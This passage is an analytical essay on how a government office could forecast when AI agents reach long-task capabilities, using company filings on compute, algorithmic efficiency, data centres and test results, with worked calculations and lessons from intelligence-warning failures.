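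The office should also list what it would expect to see if the capability were far off, so that it looks for evidence of a late arrival as well as an early one. For example, agents might go a year without managing longer tasks, or companies might cut back on unsupervised runs because fixing the errors takes too long.

### Putting companies on a common scale

Each company measures its models in its own way, so the office cannot compare the filings directly. War forecasters have the same problem. Balakrishnan and colleagues note that people have collected data on conflicts unsystematically, and they put shared data standards in the first phase of their plan, before any large simulation.

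Training compute is easy to report consistently, because it is a count of operations and companies need only agree on what to include. Algorithmic efficiency is much harder. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares how much compute older and newer methods needed to train small language models to the same level of error. The paper's comparisons include the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the LSTM, the design it replaced. The transformer needed about an eighth as much compute as the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and about one twenty-ninth as much to reach a more demanding level. Two companies could make this comparison honestly at different performance levels and report gains that differ by a factor of more than three.

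Gundlach and colleagues also found that the gains from separate improvements overlap. Multiplying the gains they measured one at a time predicted a total of about 22-fold, but a model with all the improvements gained only about eightfold. An office that received a list of separate improvements and multiplied their gains would overstate progress. The starting point matters too, because the same series of models can show exponential progress against one baseline method and none against another.

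The filing form would therefore have to specify the same comparison for every company. It could ask how much compute a company's current method needs to match what a published reference method achieves with 10<sup>22</sup> operations, and then ask the same for 10<sup>24</sup>. Each company would have to do some small training runs to answer, which would cost little compared with training a frontier model. Comparing the two answers would show whether the company's advantage over the reference method grows with scale.

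### Fitting the trend and extending it

A quantity that grows by the same factor each year forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so fitting a trend mostly means finding the line's slope. Dividing the distance left to cover by the slope gives the time remaining. If the office believes that the three-week capability will need 1,000 times today's effective compute, for example, the distance is three factors of ten.

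To estimate the slope, a forecaster could start with figures from the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, though it says existing studies cannot rule out efficiency gains anywhere from twofold to sixfold. The efficiency figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of about five to 14 months. This is equivalent to a 2.8-fold gain a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

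If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A 1,000-fold rise then takes log(1,000) divided by log(15), or about two and a half years. The table repeats the calculation with other rates.

| Case | Compute growth per year | Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute growth per year | Months to a 1,000-fold rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
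| Central estimate | 5 | 3 | 15 | 31 |
| Low efficiency gain | 5 | 2 | 10 | 36 |
| High efficiency gain | 5 | 6 | 30 | 24 |
| Slower compute growth | 4 | 3 | 12 | 33 |
| Highest efficiency estimate that Barnett cites | 5 | 60 | 300 | 15 |

Exact efficiency figures would narrow the forecast far more than exact compute figures. In the first three rows, compute growth is exactly fivefold, as it might be if a government received perfect compute filings from every company, but the forecast still ranges from two to three years. If the filings instead showed that the efficiency gain was threefold but left compute growth somewhere between fourfold and fivefold, the forecast would range from 31 to 33 months.

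The difference matters to the ministers because their scheme takes two years to build. If the capability is 36 months away, they have a year to decide, but if it is 24 months away, they have to start now. At the highest estimate that Barnett cites, they needed to start nine months ago.

Algorithmic efficiency, measured against a fixed reference as described above, is therefore the variable most worth collecting. Sarma and colleagues rate compute trends among the most robust signals of AI progress, but they explain that this rating reflects how consistent and independent a signal is, not how accurately it predicts dates. Compute is robust partly because outsiders can already measure it fairly well, so filings about it would add less.

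The 1,000-fold target is itself a guess. At 15-fold growth a year, the capability would be 25 months away if the target were 300-fold and 35 months away if it were 3,000-fold, so uncertainty about the target affects the forecast nearly as much as uncertainty about efficiency. The office could reduce this uncertainty only by collecting effective compute and test results for the same models and measuring how much longer the tasks they can complete become with each tenfold rise in effective compute. An efficiency figure filed without test results would be much less useful.

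The other complication is that compute and efficiency may not be independent. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that rising compute budgets may explain most of the measured gains in efficiency, because the most important new methods save more compute in larger runs. Suppose compute growth fell from fivefold to twofold a year. If efficiency kept improving threefold a year, a 1,000-fold rise in the two combined would take just under four years. If the efficiency gain instead shrank in step with compute growth, it would take almost six. Notices of planned training runs would then be more useful than the table suggests, because a slowdown in planned runs would be an early sign that growth in both compute and efficiency was about to slow.

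When new filings arrive, the office repeats the calculation with the updated figures. Suppose that after a year the companies report a fourfold efficiency gain instead of the expected threefold one. Effective compute has then risen 20-fold, and a further 50-fold increase is needed. If growth continues at 20-fold a year, that will take about 16 more months, and the expected arrival moves from month 31 to month 28. One year's figure may be a fluke, though, so a cautious office would move the date by less than three months.

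### Combining weak indicators

Many useful indicators are signs that either appear or don't, so they can't be extrapolated like a series. Each is weak evidence, but Bayes' rule can combine them. Suppose the office starts with a 20 percent chance that the three-week capability will arrive within two years, which is odds of one to four. For each sign, it has written down in advance how likely it would be to see the sign if the capability were that close, and how likely if it were further off. The percentages here are invented for illustration.

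| Sign in the quarter's filings | Chance of seeing it if arrival is within two years | Chance of seeing it if arrival is later | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Efficiency gain above fourfold a year | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| Planned training run well above the trend | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Agents working unsupervised for several days | 50% | 25% | 2 |

The office multiplies its starting odds by each ratio. If all three signs appear, the odds rise sixfold, from 1:4 to 6:4, which is a probability of 60 percent. Any one sign alone would raise the probability to at most 33 percent.

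The absence of an expected sign is also evidence. The office might have put the chance of a model passing a test made up of three-day projects at 70 percent if the capability were close and 40 percent if it were not. If no model passed, the chance of that result would be 30 percent in the first case and 60 percent in the second, so the odds that the capability is close would halve, and its probability would fall from 60 to 43 percent.

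Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signs are independent once the office assumes an early or a late arrival, and they probably aren't. If larger runs bring out greater efficiency gains, as the work of Gundlach and colleagues suggests, then a large gain and a large planned run are partly the same evidence. If the office counts them as one sign with a ratio of two and leaves out the failed test, it gets even odds instead of 60 percent.

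### How warnings fail

The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a manual of analytic techniques, lists three persistent problems in intelligence work: complex events, incomplete and ambiguous information, and the limits of the human mind. An AI forecasting office would face all three.

*Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026), a Hoover Institution paper, reviews cases in which governments were caught out. In 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was continuing its weapons of mass destruction programmes, partly because Saddam Hussein had repeatedly obstructed UN inspectors. After the invasion, American forces found no evidence of the programmes. Obstruction would have been strong evidence only if a ruler with nothing to hide would have let the inspectors work. If he might have obstructed them anyway, for instance to look strong to his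 neighbours, the likelihood ratio was close to one and the odds should hardly have moved. A company's order for a very large number of chips is similarly ambiguous, since the chips might be for a huge training run or for serving more customers. A filing with the company's planned split between the two uses would settle the question.

Analysts also fit new data to old expectations. Before the Tet Offensive of 1968, American analysts saw evidence of a Communist build-up in Vietnam but did not expect a major attack during the holiday. A forecaster who believes an AI capability is a decade away can similarly blame each surprising test result on a flaw in the test. Writing the ratios down beforehand makes this harder. A forecaster who has written that a fourfold efficiency gain doubles the odds has to explain why that was wrong in order to ignore such a gain.

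It doesn't help if the ratios were badly wrong to begin with. Langan Riekhof and Lin report that the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, at least five years earlier than intelligence analysts had estimated. The analysts expected a Soviet bomb but misjudged its date, which is the error an AI forecasting office would most need to avoid.

False alarms are the opposite problem, and they are hard to avoid when the event is rare. Suppose the chance that AI progress has really begun to accelerate is 2 percent in any given quarter. The office's indicators catch 90 percent of real accelerations, but they also give a false alarm in 10 percent of ordinary quarters. Out of 1,000 quarters, 20 contain a real acceleration and the office catches 18. It also raises 98 false alarms, so about five out of six alarms are wrong. If the office waits for alarms in two consecutive quarters,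 and the errors in each quarter are independent, false alarms fall to about ten and correct alarms to about 16. Most alarms are then correct, but each comes three months later.

After false alarms, officials will be slower to believe the next warning, and the office will be slower to issue one. *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013), a CIA study released in 2016, finds that analysts hesitate to warn because they fear raising a false alarm, being wrong, upsetting a consensus or annoying their superiors. An office that publishes a probability every quarter avoids some of this hesitation, because it never has to decide whether to sound an alarm. It can raise its estimate from 20 percent to 30 percent without anyone risking their career.

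A warning has to reach the people who can act on it. Langan Riekhof and Lin point out that before the attacks of 11 September 2001, legal and cultural barriers kept foreign intelligence agencies and domestic police from sharing what they knew in time. California's rule that only staff with a need to know may see the quarterly summaries could similarly keep AI forecasts from the people who plan retraining schemes, if they work in a different government from those who read the filings.

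### How old the figures are

Figures in filings go out of date quickly because AI improves fast. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every four months, the current level is about 1.7 times a figure that is 90 days old. If the doubling time is seven months, which Bengio and colleagues report as the average over the past six years for tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the current level is about 1.3 times that figure.

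How out of date the office's figures get depends on when companies have to file. The table assumes each figure reaches the office 15 days after the company measures it. It shows the worst case, just before the next figure arrives. Under event-based filing, a company files whenever its best result has risen 25% since its last filing.

| Schedule | True level relative to the last figure, four-month doubling | Two-month doubling |
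| --- | --- | --- |
| Quarterly | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |
| Monthly | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| Event-based, after each 25 percent rise | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |

At the slower pace, monthly and event-based filing are about equally good. When progress speeds up, the error under quarterly filing nearly doubles, while the error under event-based filing barely changes because the companies file more often. Event-based filings would come about every 39 days at a four-month doubling time and about every 20 days at a two-month doubling time, so the office could see the acceleration from the filing dates alone.

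If companies file only when a result passes a set threshold, they have to test their models constantly to know when to file. A company that stops testing will file nothing, and the office could not tell whether progress had stopped or only the testing had. A quarterly deadline removes that doubt because the office would notice a missing form. The best arrangement is probably a full form each quarter, with a short notice in between whenever a result passes the threshold.

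Developers would have filed short notices often in late 2025. Sarma and colleagues count four major model releases from four companies in the 25 days from 17 November to 11 December, each briefly taking top positions on capability tests. A quarterly form dated 31 December would have recorded the companies' final positions but not the order in which they reached them. The yearly International AI Safety Report had the same problem, and its editors published two updates between the first and second editions.

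An office can correct for a late figure if the growth rate is steady. For example, if the figure doubles every four months, the office can multiply a 90-day-old figure by 1.7 to estimate its current value. This correction fails when the growth rate has changed since the last filing, so the main benefit of frequent filing is that the office notices such a change sooner.

### If progress suddenly accelerates

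Extrapolation assumes the future will resemble the past, but progress might jump. Bengio and colleagues mention that language models improved sharply at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step, where a steady improvement with size might have been expected. Trends in compute or efficiency would not have predicted when that would happen. They add that researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are. The overall pace of progress might also change, most plausibly because AI systems take over AI research. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues describe, forecasters estimated the chance that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20 percent among specialists in AI forecasting and 8 percent among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records, although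 forecasters gave 18 percent for a future in which AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

The usual reply is that the office should watch the growth rate as well as the level. Sarma and colleagues ask for monitoring that can detect breaks in a trend, not merely extend it. This works up to a point, but measurement error delays confirmation of a break. Suppose the time horizon has been doubling every four months and starts doubling every two. After three months, the old trend predicts a 1.7-fold rise and the companies report a 2.8-fold rise. If each measurement can be 25% too high or too low, errors in opposite directions could produce the whole gap. After six months, the old trend predicts a 2.8-fold rise and the companies report an eightfold rise, a gap too large for such errors to explain. Quarterly filing would therefore confirm the change after about six months.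 Monthly filing would confirm it after about four, when the old trend predicts a twofold rise and the companies report a fourfold rise.

Now suppose the capability was six doublings away when the change happened. At the old pace, that would have taken two years, just enough for the ministers' scheme. By the time quarterly filings confirm the change, only three doublings remain, which will take six months. Monthly filings would leave about eight months. Either is enough time to extend existing benefits but not to build a new system. So for policies that take years, watching the growth rate doesn't answer the objection. The ministers would have to act on the chance of an acceleration before any filing showed one.

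Suppose the capability will arrive a few months after the scheme opens if the steady trend continues, so that only an acceleration would leave the ministers unprepared. If they start preparing once the probability of an acceleration passes 10 percent, the pilot study's specialists, at 20 percent, would tell them to start now, and its superforecasters, at 8 percent, would tell them to wait. Filings could help to settle this disagreement by reporting what would cause an acceleration, such as how much research AI systems are doing, before the effect appears in test results.

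### Recording and scoring

The office should record each forecast with its date, its probability and the rule for deciding the outcome. A common score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is one if the event happens and zero if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a 60 percent forecast scores 0.16 and a 20 percent forecast scores 0.64. The office should score two forecasts for each event, one that uses the filings and one that uses only public data, because the difference between their average scores is the best measure of how much the filings improve the forecasts.

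The difference would mean little without many events, which is another reason to forecast short milestones. Sarma and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. By keeping systematic scores, the organisers could identify the people and methods that did substantially better than the rest and give their predictions more weight.

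This score ignores lead time. An office that put the probability at 10 percent until six months before the capability arrived, and then at 95 percent, would have an excellent final score but would have been useless to the ministers. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) argues against treating intelligence warnings as plain successes or failures, and the same applies to these forecasts. The office could score the forecasts it held two years and one year before the event, and report both scores.

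Forecasts can also change what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The semiconductor industry adopted it as a planning target, and Gordon Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. A government forecast of imminent automation might attract investment that brings the date forward, or prompt rules that push it back, and either would make the forecast's score misleading. The office can reduce this problem by stating the conditions a forecast assumes, for example that no new law limits training runs. Sarma and colleagues also propose that outsiders test the forecasting model by rebuilding it independently, varying its assumptions and constructing scenarios in which it fails.

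### What is still missing

Much of what this procedure needs does not exist yet. Sarma and colleagues identify gaps in standard indicators, near-real-time monitoring, and reporting methods that protect company secrets.

For AI research automation, they suggest that companies track the number and length of experiments AI agents run, the share of code changes and experiments agents write, their error rates, and the kinds of research problem staff hand to them. They also suggest that each company build its own internal model of how far automation has gone, with data that could stay private for now. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) also proposes a set of metrics, assigns companies, governments and non-profit research groups each a role in developing them, and recommends starting with the ones everybody has neglected.

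Sarma and colleagues argue that yearly assessments will be too slow if very powerful AI arrives in the late 2020s. They expect forecasting to resemble quantitative finance, with analysts running many statistical models on fast-moving data and adjusting the results by judgment. The data would include spending on compute, test results, internal use and hiring plans. They imagine a dashboard that adds to Epoch AI's public figures the reported results on dangerous capabilities and, where possible, measures of how far autonomous agents have spread into critical work. They think the companies are best placed to run such models because they hold the most informative data. The government would then rely on the companies for forecasts as well as figures. It could avoid relying on their forecasts by asking for the underlying figures and running its own models. This reliance on the companies is one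 reason that Chan and colleagues want the government to fund measurement by third parties.

Protecting secrets is the least developed part. Sarma and colleagues leave open which indicators are the minimum, how far to aggregate them, and how a company could send regular updates without revealing anything proprietary. The worked example suggests a partial answer, because to fit a trend the office needs a quantity's growth rate more than the quantity itself. A company could report that matching the reference model now takes 35 percent of the compute it took a year ago, without explaining how, and the office could calculate an efficiency gain of just under threefold.

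Aggregating the companies' answers would protect them further, but it would hide the fastest company's figure, which matters most because the capability arrives when the first company reaches it. Suppose five companies report yearly efficiency gains of 2, 2.5, 3, 3 and 6. The median is 3, which puts the 1,000-fold rise 31 months away. The company with the sixfold gain would get there in 24 months if it kept up that pace and its compute grew as fast as everyone else's. Ministers who saw only a forecast based on the median would then expect the capability seven months too late. The office would need to see each company's figure, and the natural compromise is for it to keep those figures confidential and publish only the forecast.

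## What records of computing power have predicted

A government could start its record of training compute from existing estimates. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. Companies' own figures would make these estimates somewhat more precise. The more serious doubt is whether larger training runs still produce more capable models.

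### How outsiders estimate training compute

If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of training data, outsiders can estimate the computing power used to train it. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) gives the usual approximation. Training takes about six operations for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, two to process the token and four to work out how to change the parameter. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would take about 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, close to common estimates for GPT-4. If the developer publishes nothing, outsiders have to guess how many chips it used, for how long, and at what fraction of their top speed. An error in any of these guesses makes the estimate wrong by the same proportion.

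Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of four- to sixfold annual growth in computing power. That range is narrow for a single year, but over three years it widens to between 64-fold and 216-fold. The length of the period matters as much as the growth rate. Bengio and colleagues write in their summary that the largest training runs could grow 125-fold by 2030, but give a figure of about 3,000-fold in their main text. Fivefold annual growth gives 125-fold after three years and 3,125-fold after five, so the two figures probably describe the same trend over different periods.

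The series also omits many models and has no compute estimate for others. Epoch AI includes only models it considers notable, for reasons such as a highly cited paper, a record on a well-known test, or wide use. A model that a company keeps for its own engineers would rarely qualify. Epoch AI checked whether growth had sped up, jumped, or followed a curve steeper than an exponential, but none of these patterns fitted the available data reliably better than steady exponential growth. This gives some support for extending the trend, though a sample this incomplete could miss a change.

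Growth in training compute may slow when training runs stop getting longer. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year, and argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. On the current trend, developers will reach that limit around 2027, with an interval from 2025 to 2029. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, annual growth in compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, and compute would rise 46-fold in three years instead of 125-fold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips. A filing that stated the planned length and number of chips for each run would show whether they were doing so, and would also cover models that are never released to the public.

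### Clusters and data centres

A training run needs a large group of connected chips, so the size of the largest clusters limits the size of the largest runs. Analysts usually measure capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's peak speed. The table compares the main data series.

| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Main source of doubt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
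| Training compute of frontier language models | Since 2020 | 5-fold | Interval of 4 to 6 |
| Speed of the leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 2.5-fold | Data cover only 10–20% of world capacity |
| Computing capacity of the largest data centre | Since August 2024 | 3.3-fold | Ten observations; 2.3 to 5.1 in simulations of measurement error |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre | Since mid-2024 | 2.3-fold | Most power figures are estimates from imagery and permits |
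| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5-fold | Rate was about 6-fold in 2023 |

The supercomputer row comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 systems, and the other rows come from Epoch AI. If clusters grow 2.5-fold a year and training runs lengthen 1.4-fold, training compute would grow 3.5-fold a year, which is less than the fivefold growth in the table. The difference may be due to companies giving a larger share of their chips to a single run, or to errors in the estimates.

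Ranking data centers by power can also produce a different leader than ranking them by computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists Amazon's New Carlisle, built for Anthropic, as the largest site in November, with about 1,037 megawatts. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 had about 946 megawatts, but Epoch AI ranks it first by computing capacity, with 1.5 million H100 equivalents, because some chips do more work per watt.

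Much of this work starts from satellite photographs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the steps. Modern AI chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment sits outside the building, where a satellite can see it. Analysts identify the type of cooler, count the units and their fans, and estimate how much heat they can remove. From that they work out the power available to the computers. They then infer the likely type of chip from what the owner has been buying and estimate the number of chips. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity listed in a permit document.

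The method can also produce large errors. The analysts first misidentified the type of cooler at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. They now expect 80 percent of their power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Their database covers an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with an interval from 30 to 79 percent. The method misses some standard Amazon buildings because they have no obvious cooling fans outside. The group searches hardest for the biggest sites, so its coverage of the record-setting ones is probably better than the 46 percent suggests.

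Satellite images don't show who is using the chips or what for. The arrangement between a data centre's owner and the AI company renting it is often secret, according to Epoch AI, whose entry for Google's Omaha site lists the user as Google DeepMind with the label "speculative". According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have disclosed its capacity over time. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The estimate for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100 equivalents, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between the laboratory and its other businesses. Google could remove that uncertainty by reporting the laboratory's share in a filing.

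A filing could also break the number down by use. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing about equally between research and serving customers. In 2024, according to Epoch AI, it used most of its computing for experiments rather than for final training runs or customers. The training-compute series measures only final runs, so a company could double its research computing while the series stayed flat.

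### Why governments chose compute

Governments usually care about what a model can do, and compute is a stand-in for that. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out the case for using it. Developers know how much compute they plan to use before training starts, but they often learn what a system can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. Compute can also be measured by counting operations. The chips and buildings are expensive and hard to hide, and few companies can afford them, so a regulator would need to watch only five to ten companies. Many steps in making advanced chips have just one to three suppliers in the world, compared with six to 59 for each of the goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list.

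The argument also needs compute to predict performance, and to some extent it does. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between a model's size and training data and how well it predicts text. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues quote a widely used form:

L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

Here L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that remains however large N and D become, and researchers fit A, B, α and β from smaller experiments. A company that has done those experiments can estimate a large model's loss before training it. According to Bengio and colleagues, the relationship has held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but it is not guaranteed to continue.

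Officials want to know which tasks a model will be able to do, though, and predicting that from loss is much less reliable than predicting the loss itself. One method fits an S-shaped curve to a test's scores. As loss falls, accuracy stays low at first, climbs steeply around a particular loss, and then levels off. For an existing test, a forecaster can use older models' scores to estimate where the climb occurs. If every model so far has failed a task, all the data lie on the flat bottom of the curve, and almost any position for the climb fits them equally well. So a company could tell a government exactly how large its next training run would be and what loss to expect, and still not know whether the model could complete a three-week software project.

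In September 2024, Belfield named developments that would weaken his case, including failing scaling laws, major improvements in algorithms, and advances in training across separate sites. Around the same time, researchers developed methods that changed how much training compute a good model needs.

### How GPT-5 broke the pattern

OpenAI used to increase training compute about 100-fold with each full generation of its GPT models. GPT-5, released in August 2025, very probably used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet outperformed it on many useful tasks, including coding and search. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains this in terms of the two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In post-training, developers refine it, increasingly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and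 learns from its successes. Until recently, most developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training.

With the methods that appeared around September 2024, tripling post-training became at least as useful as tripling pre-training, and a developer could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. For example, a model that would have needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would need only $20 million of pre-training with the same $2 million of post-training. The tenfold figure is rough and varies between tests.

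A government that collected figures only on total training compute could have missed the change. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute for pre-training and one for post-training. If it raises post-training compute tenfold, the total rises only 9 percent, from 101 units to 110. But if the gain is as large as the estimate implies, the model improves about as much as it would from a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. The government might see the small rise in the total and conclude that progress was slowing when it was speeding up. To detect the change, it would need separate figures for pre-training and post-training.

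Epoch AI also noted that in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the best-performing models used less than three times its training compute. Fivefold annual growth would have multiplied training compute by about 56 over that period. The fivefold trend held because it follows the models that use the most compute, which have often not been the best. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, was trained with a very large amount of compute but did not clearly beat its rivals.

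The pattern may have been temporary. By one estimate, developers were scaling this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, a stage that begins at 1 percent of pre-training compute matches it in eight months, and each further increase then takes as much compute as a larger pre-training run would. Epoch AI therefore expected training compute to resume its earlier growth within about a year, and GPT-6 to use more than GPT-4.5 had. A compute figure from OpenAI would show whether that forecast was right and help show whether the break in an otherwise useful series was temporary or lasting.

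Even an honestly reported compute figure depends on what the company counts. A developer can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, or train the small model to imitate the large one's answers, which is called distillation. The small model may then perform far better than expected from its own training compute. If one company includes the large model's compute in its figure and another leaves it out, the two figures aren't comparable.

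Developers have also shifted computing power from training models to running them. A model can work through a problem in many steps before it answers, or try it several times and choose among the results. Bengio and colleagues report that when researchers gave the same model, s1, more computing power per question, it scored substantially better on mathematics and science problems. A model's performance therefore depends partly on how much computing power its owner uses for each answer, and that can change after the developer files its report.

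The compute spent per question affects forecast dates as well as scores. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe a common pattern in which accuracy rises by roughly the same amount each time the compute per question is multiplied by the same factor. Suppose a model completes 30 percent of three-week projects at the normal cost, 40 percent at ten times that cost and 50 percent at a hundred times. Its developer could reach the ministers' 50 percent mark immediately, but few employers would pay a hundred times the normal price. The cost of a unit of this computing fell by an estimated 90 percent over 18 months. If that rate continued, the 50 percent result would cost today's normal price in three years. If filings reported the compute spent on each task alongside the test score, officials could distinguish a first demonstration from a tool that offices are about to buy.

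### The falling price of a fixed capability

Gains in algorithmic efficiency also compound. Bengio and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves about threefold a year, though the rate could be anywhere from twofold to sixfold. At the upper bound of current estimates, they write, models could reach the same capabilities with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030.

That last range looks too low for an upper bound. Over four years, a twofold yearly gain compounds to 16-fold, a threefold gain to 81-fold and a sixfold gain to about 1,300-fold. The low and central rates would therefore produce roughly the 10- to 100-fold saving, but the high rate would produce more than ten times the top of that range.

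Even the smaller saving would change which companies a government hears from. A model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take between 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> by 2030, below the American reporting threshold. Outsiders could also miss many of these models, since Epoch AI warns that the true number of published models well below the frontier could easily be four times its projections. It has also suggested that frontier capabilities are likely to become widely available in less than a year. A government relying on compute filings would therefore miss a capability's spread to smaller developers. The filings would still cover the companies most likely to reach it first, because those companies can apply the same methods to much larger runs.

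### What planned data centres can show

Whatever methods a company uses, it cannot train on chips it doesn't have, and Epoch AI finds that a data centre drawing a gigawatt takes about two years to build. The buildings, permits and power lines appear well before the chips do, so Epoch AI can usually follow sites two to three years ahead. This is the only series that gives the ministers enough time for their retraining scheme.

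Epoch AI's timeline for Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana starts in December 2024, when the site had no computing capacity, and ends in January 2028, when the group expects it to have 3.7 million H100 equivalents. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do around 70 runs the size of GPT-4's in 90 to 100 days. Atlanta then had about 370,000 H100 equivalents, a tenth of Hyperion's planned capacity. If GPT-4 took 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, as Belfield states, Hyperion could do about 1.4 × 10<sup>28</sup> in the same time, nearly 30 times as many as in the largest training run Epoch AI lists, xAI's Grok 4.

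An office could use this to estimate an earliest date. Suppose, for illustration, that the three-week capability needs 10<sup>29</sup> operations with the methods of December 2026, and that Meta starts a run on all of Hyperion the day it opens. With no better methods, the run would finish in late 2029. If efficiency doubles every year until the run begins, it would finish around November 2028. At threefold a year it would finish in late July 2028, and at sixfold in early April 2028. The ministers would learn that Meta is very unlikely to reach the capability with Hyperion before the spring of 2028. That is sixteen months away, so they could not safely put off a scheme that takes two years.

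The result depends heavily on the assumed 10<sup>29</sup>. If the capability needed a tenth as much, existing sites could already provide it. If it needed ten times as much, the work would take Hyperion more than five years even with threefold efficiency gains, and the ministers could run their pilot. An upper limit on compute is most useful for ruling out early dates for capabilities that need a very large amount of it, and only if there is a defensible estimate of that amount.

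The limit is fairly firm for the next year or two. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It had reviewed every known site that might set a record and concluded that growth was unlikely to beat the existing trend through 2028. Delays are more likely than early openings. In January 2025, for example, Microsoft paused work on the second phase of its Wisconsin site. Estimates can also prove too low. In June Epoch projected 1.1 million H100 equivalents at Colossus 2 from July, but by November its estimate was 1.5 million, more than a third higher. Companies can also link several sites for one run, so a company's limit could exceed the capacity of its largest building. This is uncommon, and developers have so far demonstrated it only below the frontier.

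Chip sales set a looser limit on how fast developers' computing power can grow. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, so they could expand theirs faster than total supply for some years by taking a larger share. An office that assumed their computing power would grow only as fast as chip sales would set its limit too low. Companies could report their purchase and rental contracts, which would show such a shift before the chips were running.

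The record also shows well who could reach the largest scale. In Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity, or roughly 105,000 H100 equivalents. The largest American site passed that level around the end of 2024, so a Chinese developer relying on Horinger alone would be about two years behind in scale, though it might also rent chips abroad. Filings would add the most to what satellites show on this question. Epoch AI's June projections included a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, with 3.5 million H100 equivalents by November 2027, nearly as large as Hyperion, but did not identify its owner or user. If the user is already a leading developer, that company's upper limit rises sharply, but the forecast may hardly change if the site will serve ordinary cloud customers.

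Regular filings on planned clusters and runs could therefore give a government a reliable upper limit on training scale one to two years ahead, and a list of the few companies able to approach it. The government could not use them to predict when a particular capability will arrive, because that depends on how much of its capacity a company uses for training, how efficient its methods have become, and how much compute it uses for each answer. Most of all, it depends on what capabilities a given amount of compute produces, which only test results for the same models can show.

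## What trends in test results have predicted

Three organisations keep long series of test results covering models from several companies. METR, a research nonprofit, tracks the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures how well models carry out cyberattacks. In all three series, extending the older trend would have underestimated later results. More recent trends did better, but they have been tested over only a short period.

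### METR's time horizons

METR introduced *time horizon* in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) as a way to express AI capabilities in human terms. It now has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled professionals to do them while being timed. It usually gets about four attempts at each task and averages the times of the successful ones. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR has no usable measurement for 29 percent of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate for those. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results.

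METR next fits a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the length of the task. In the form METR first used, the curve is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log<sub>2</sub> t

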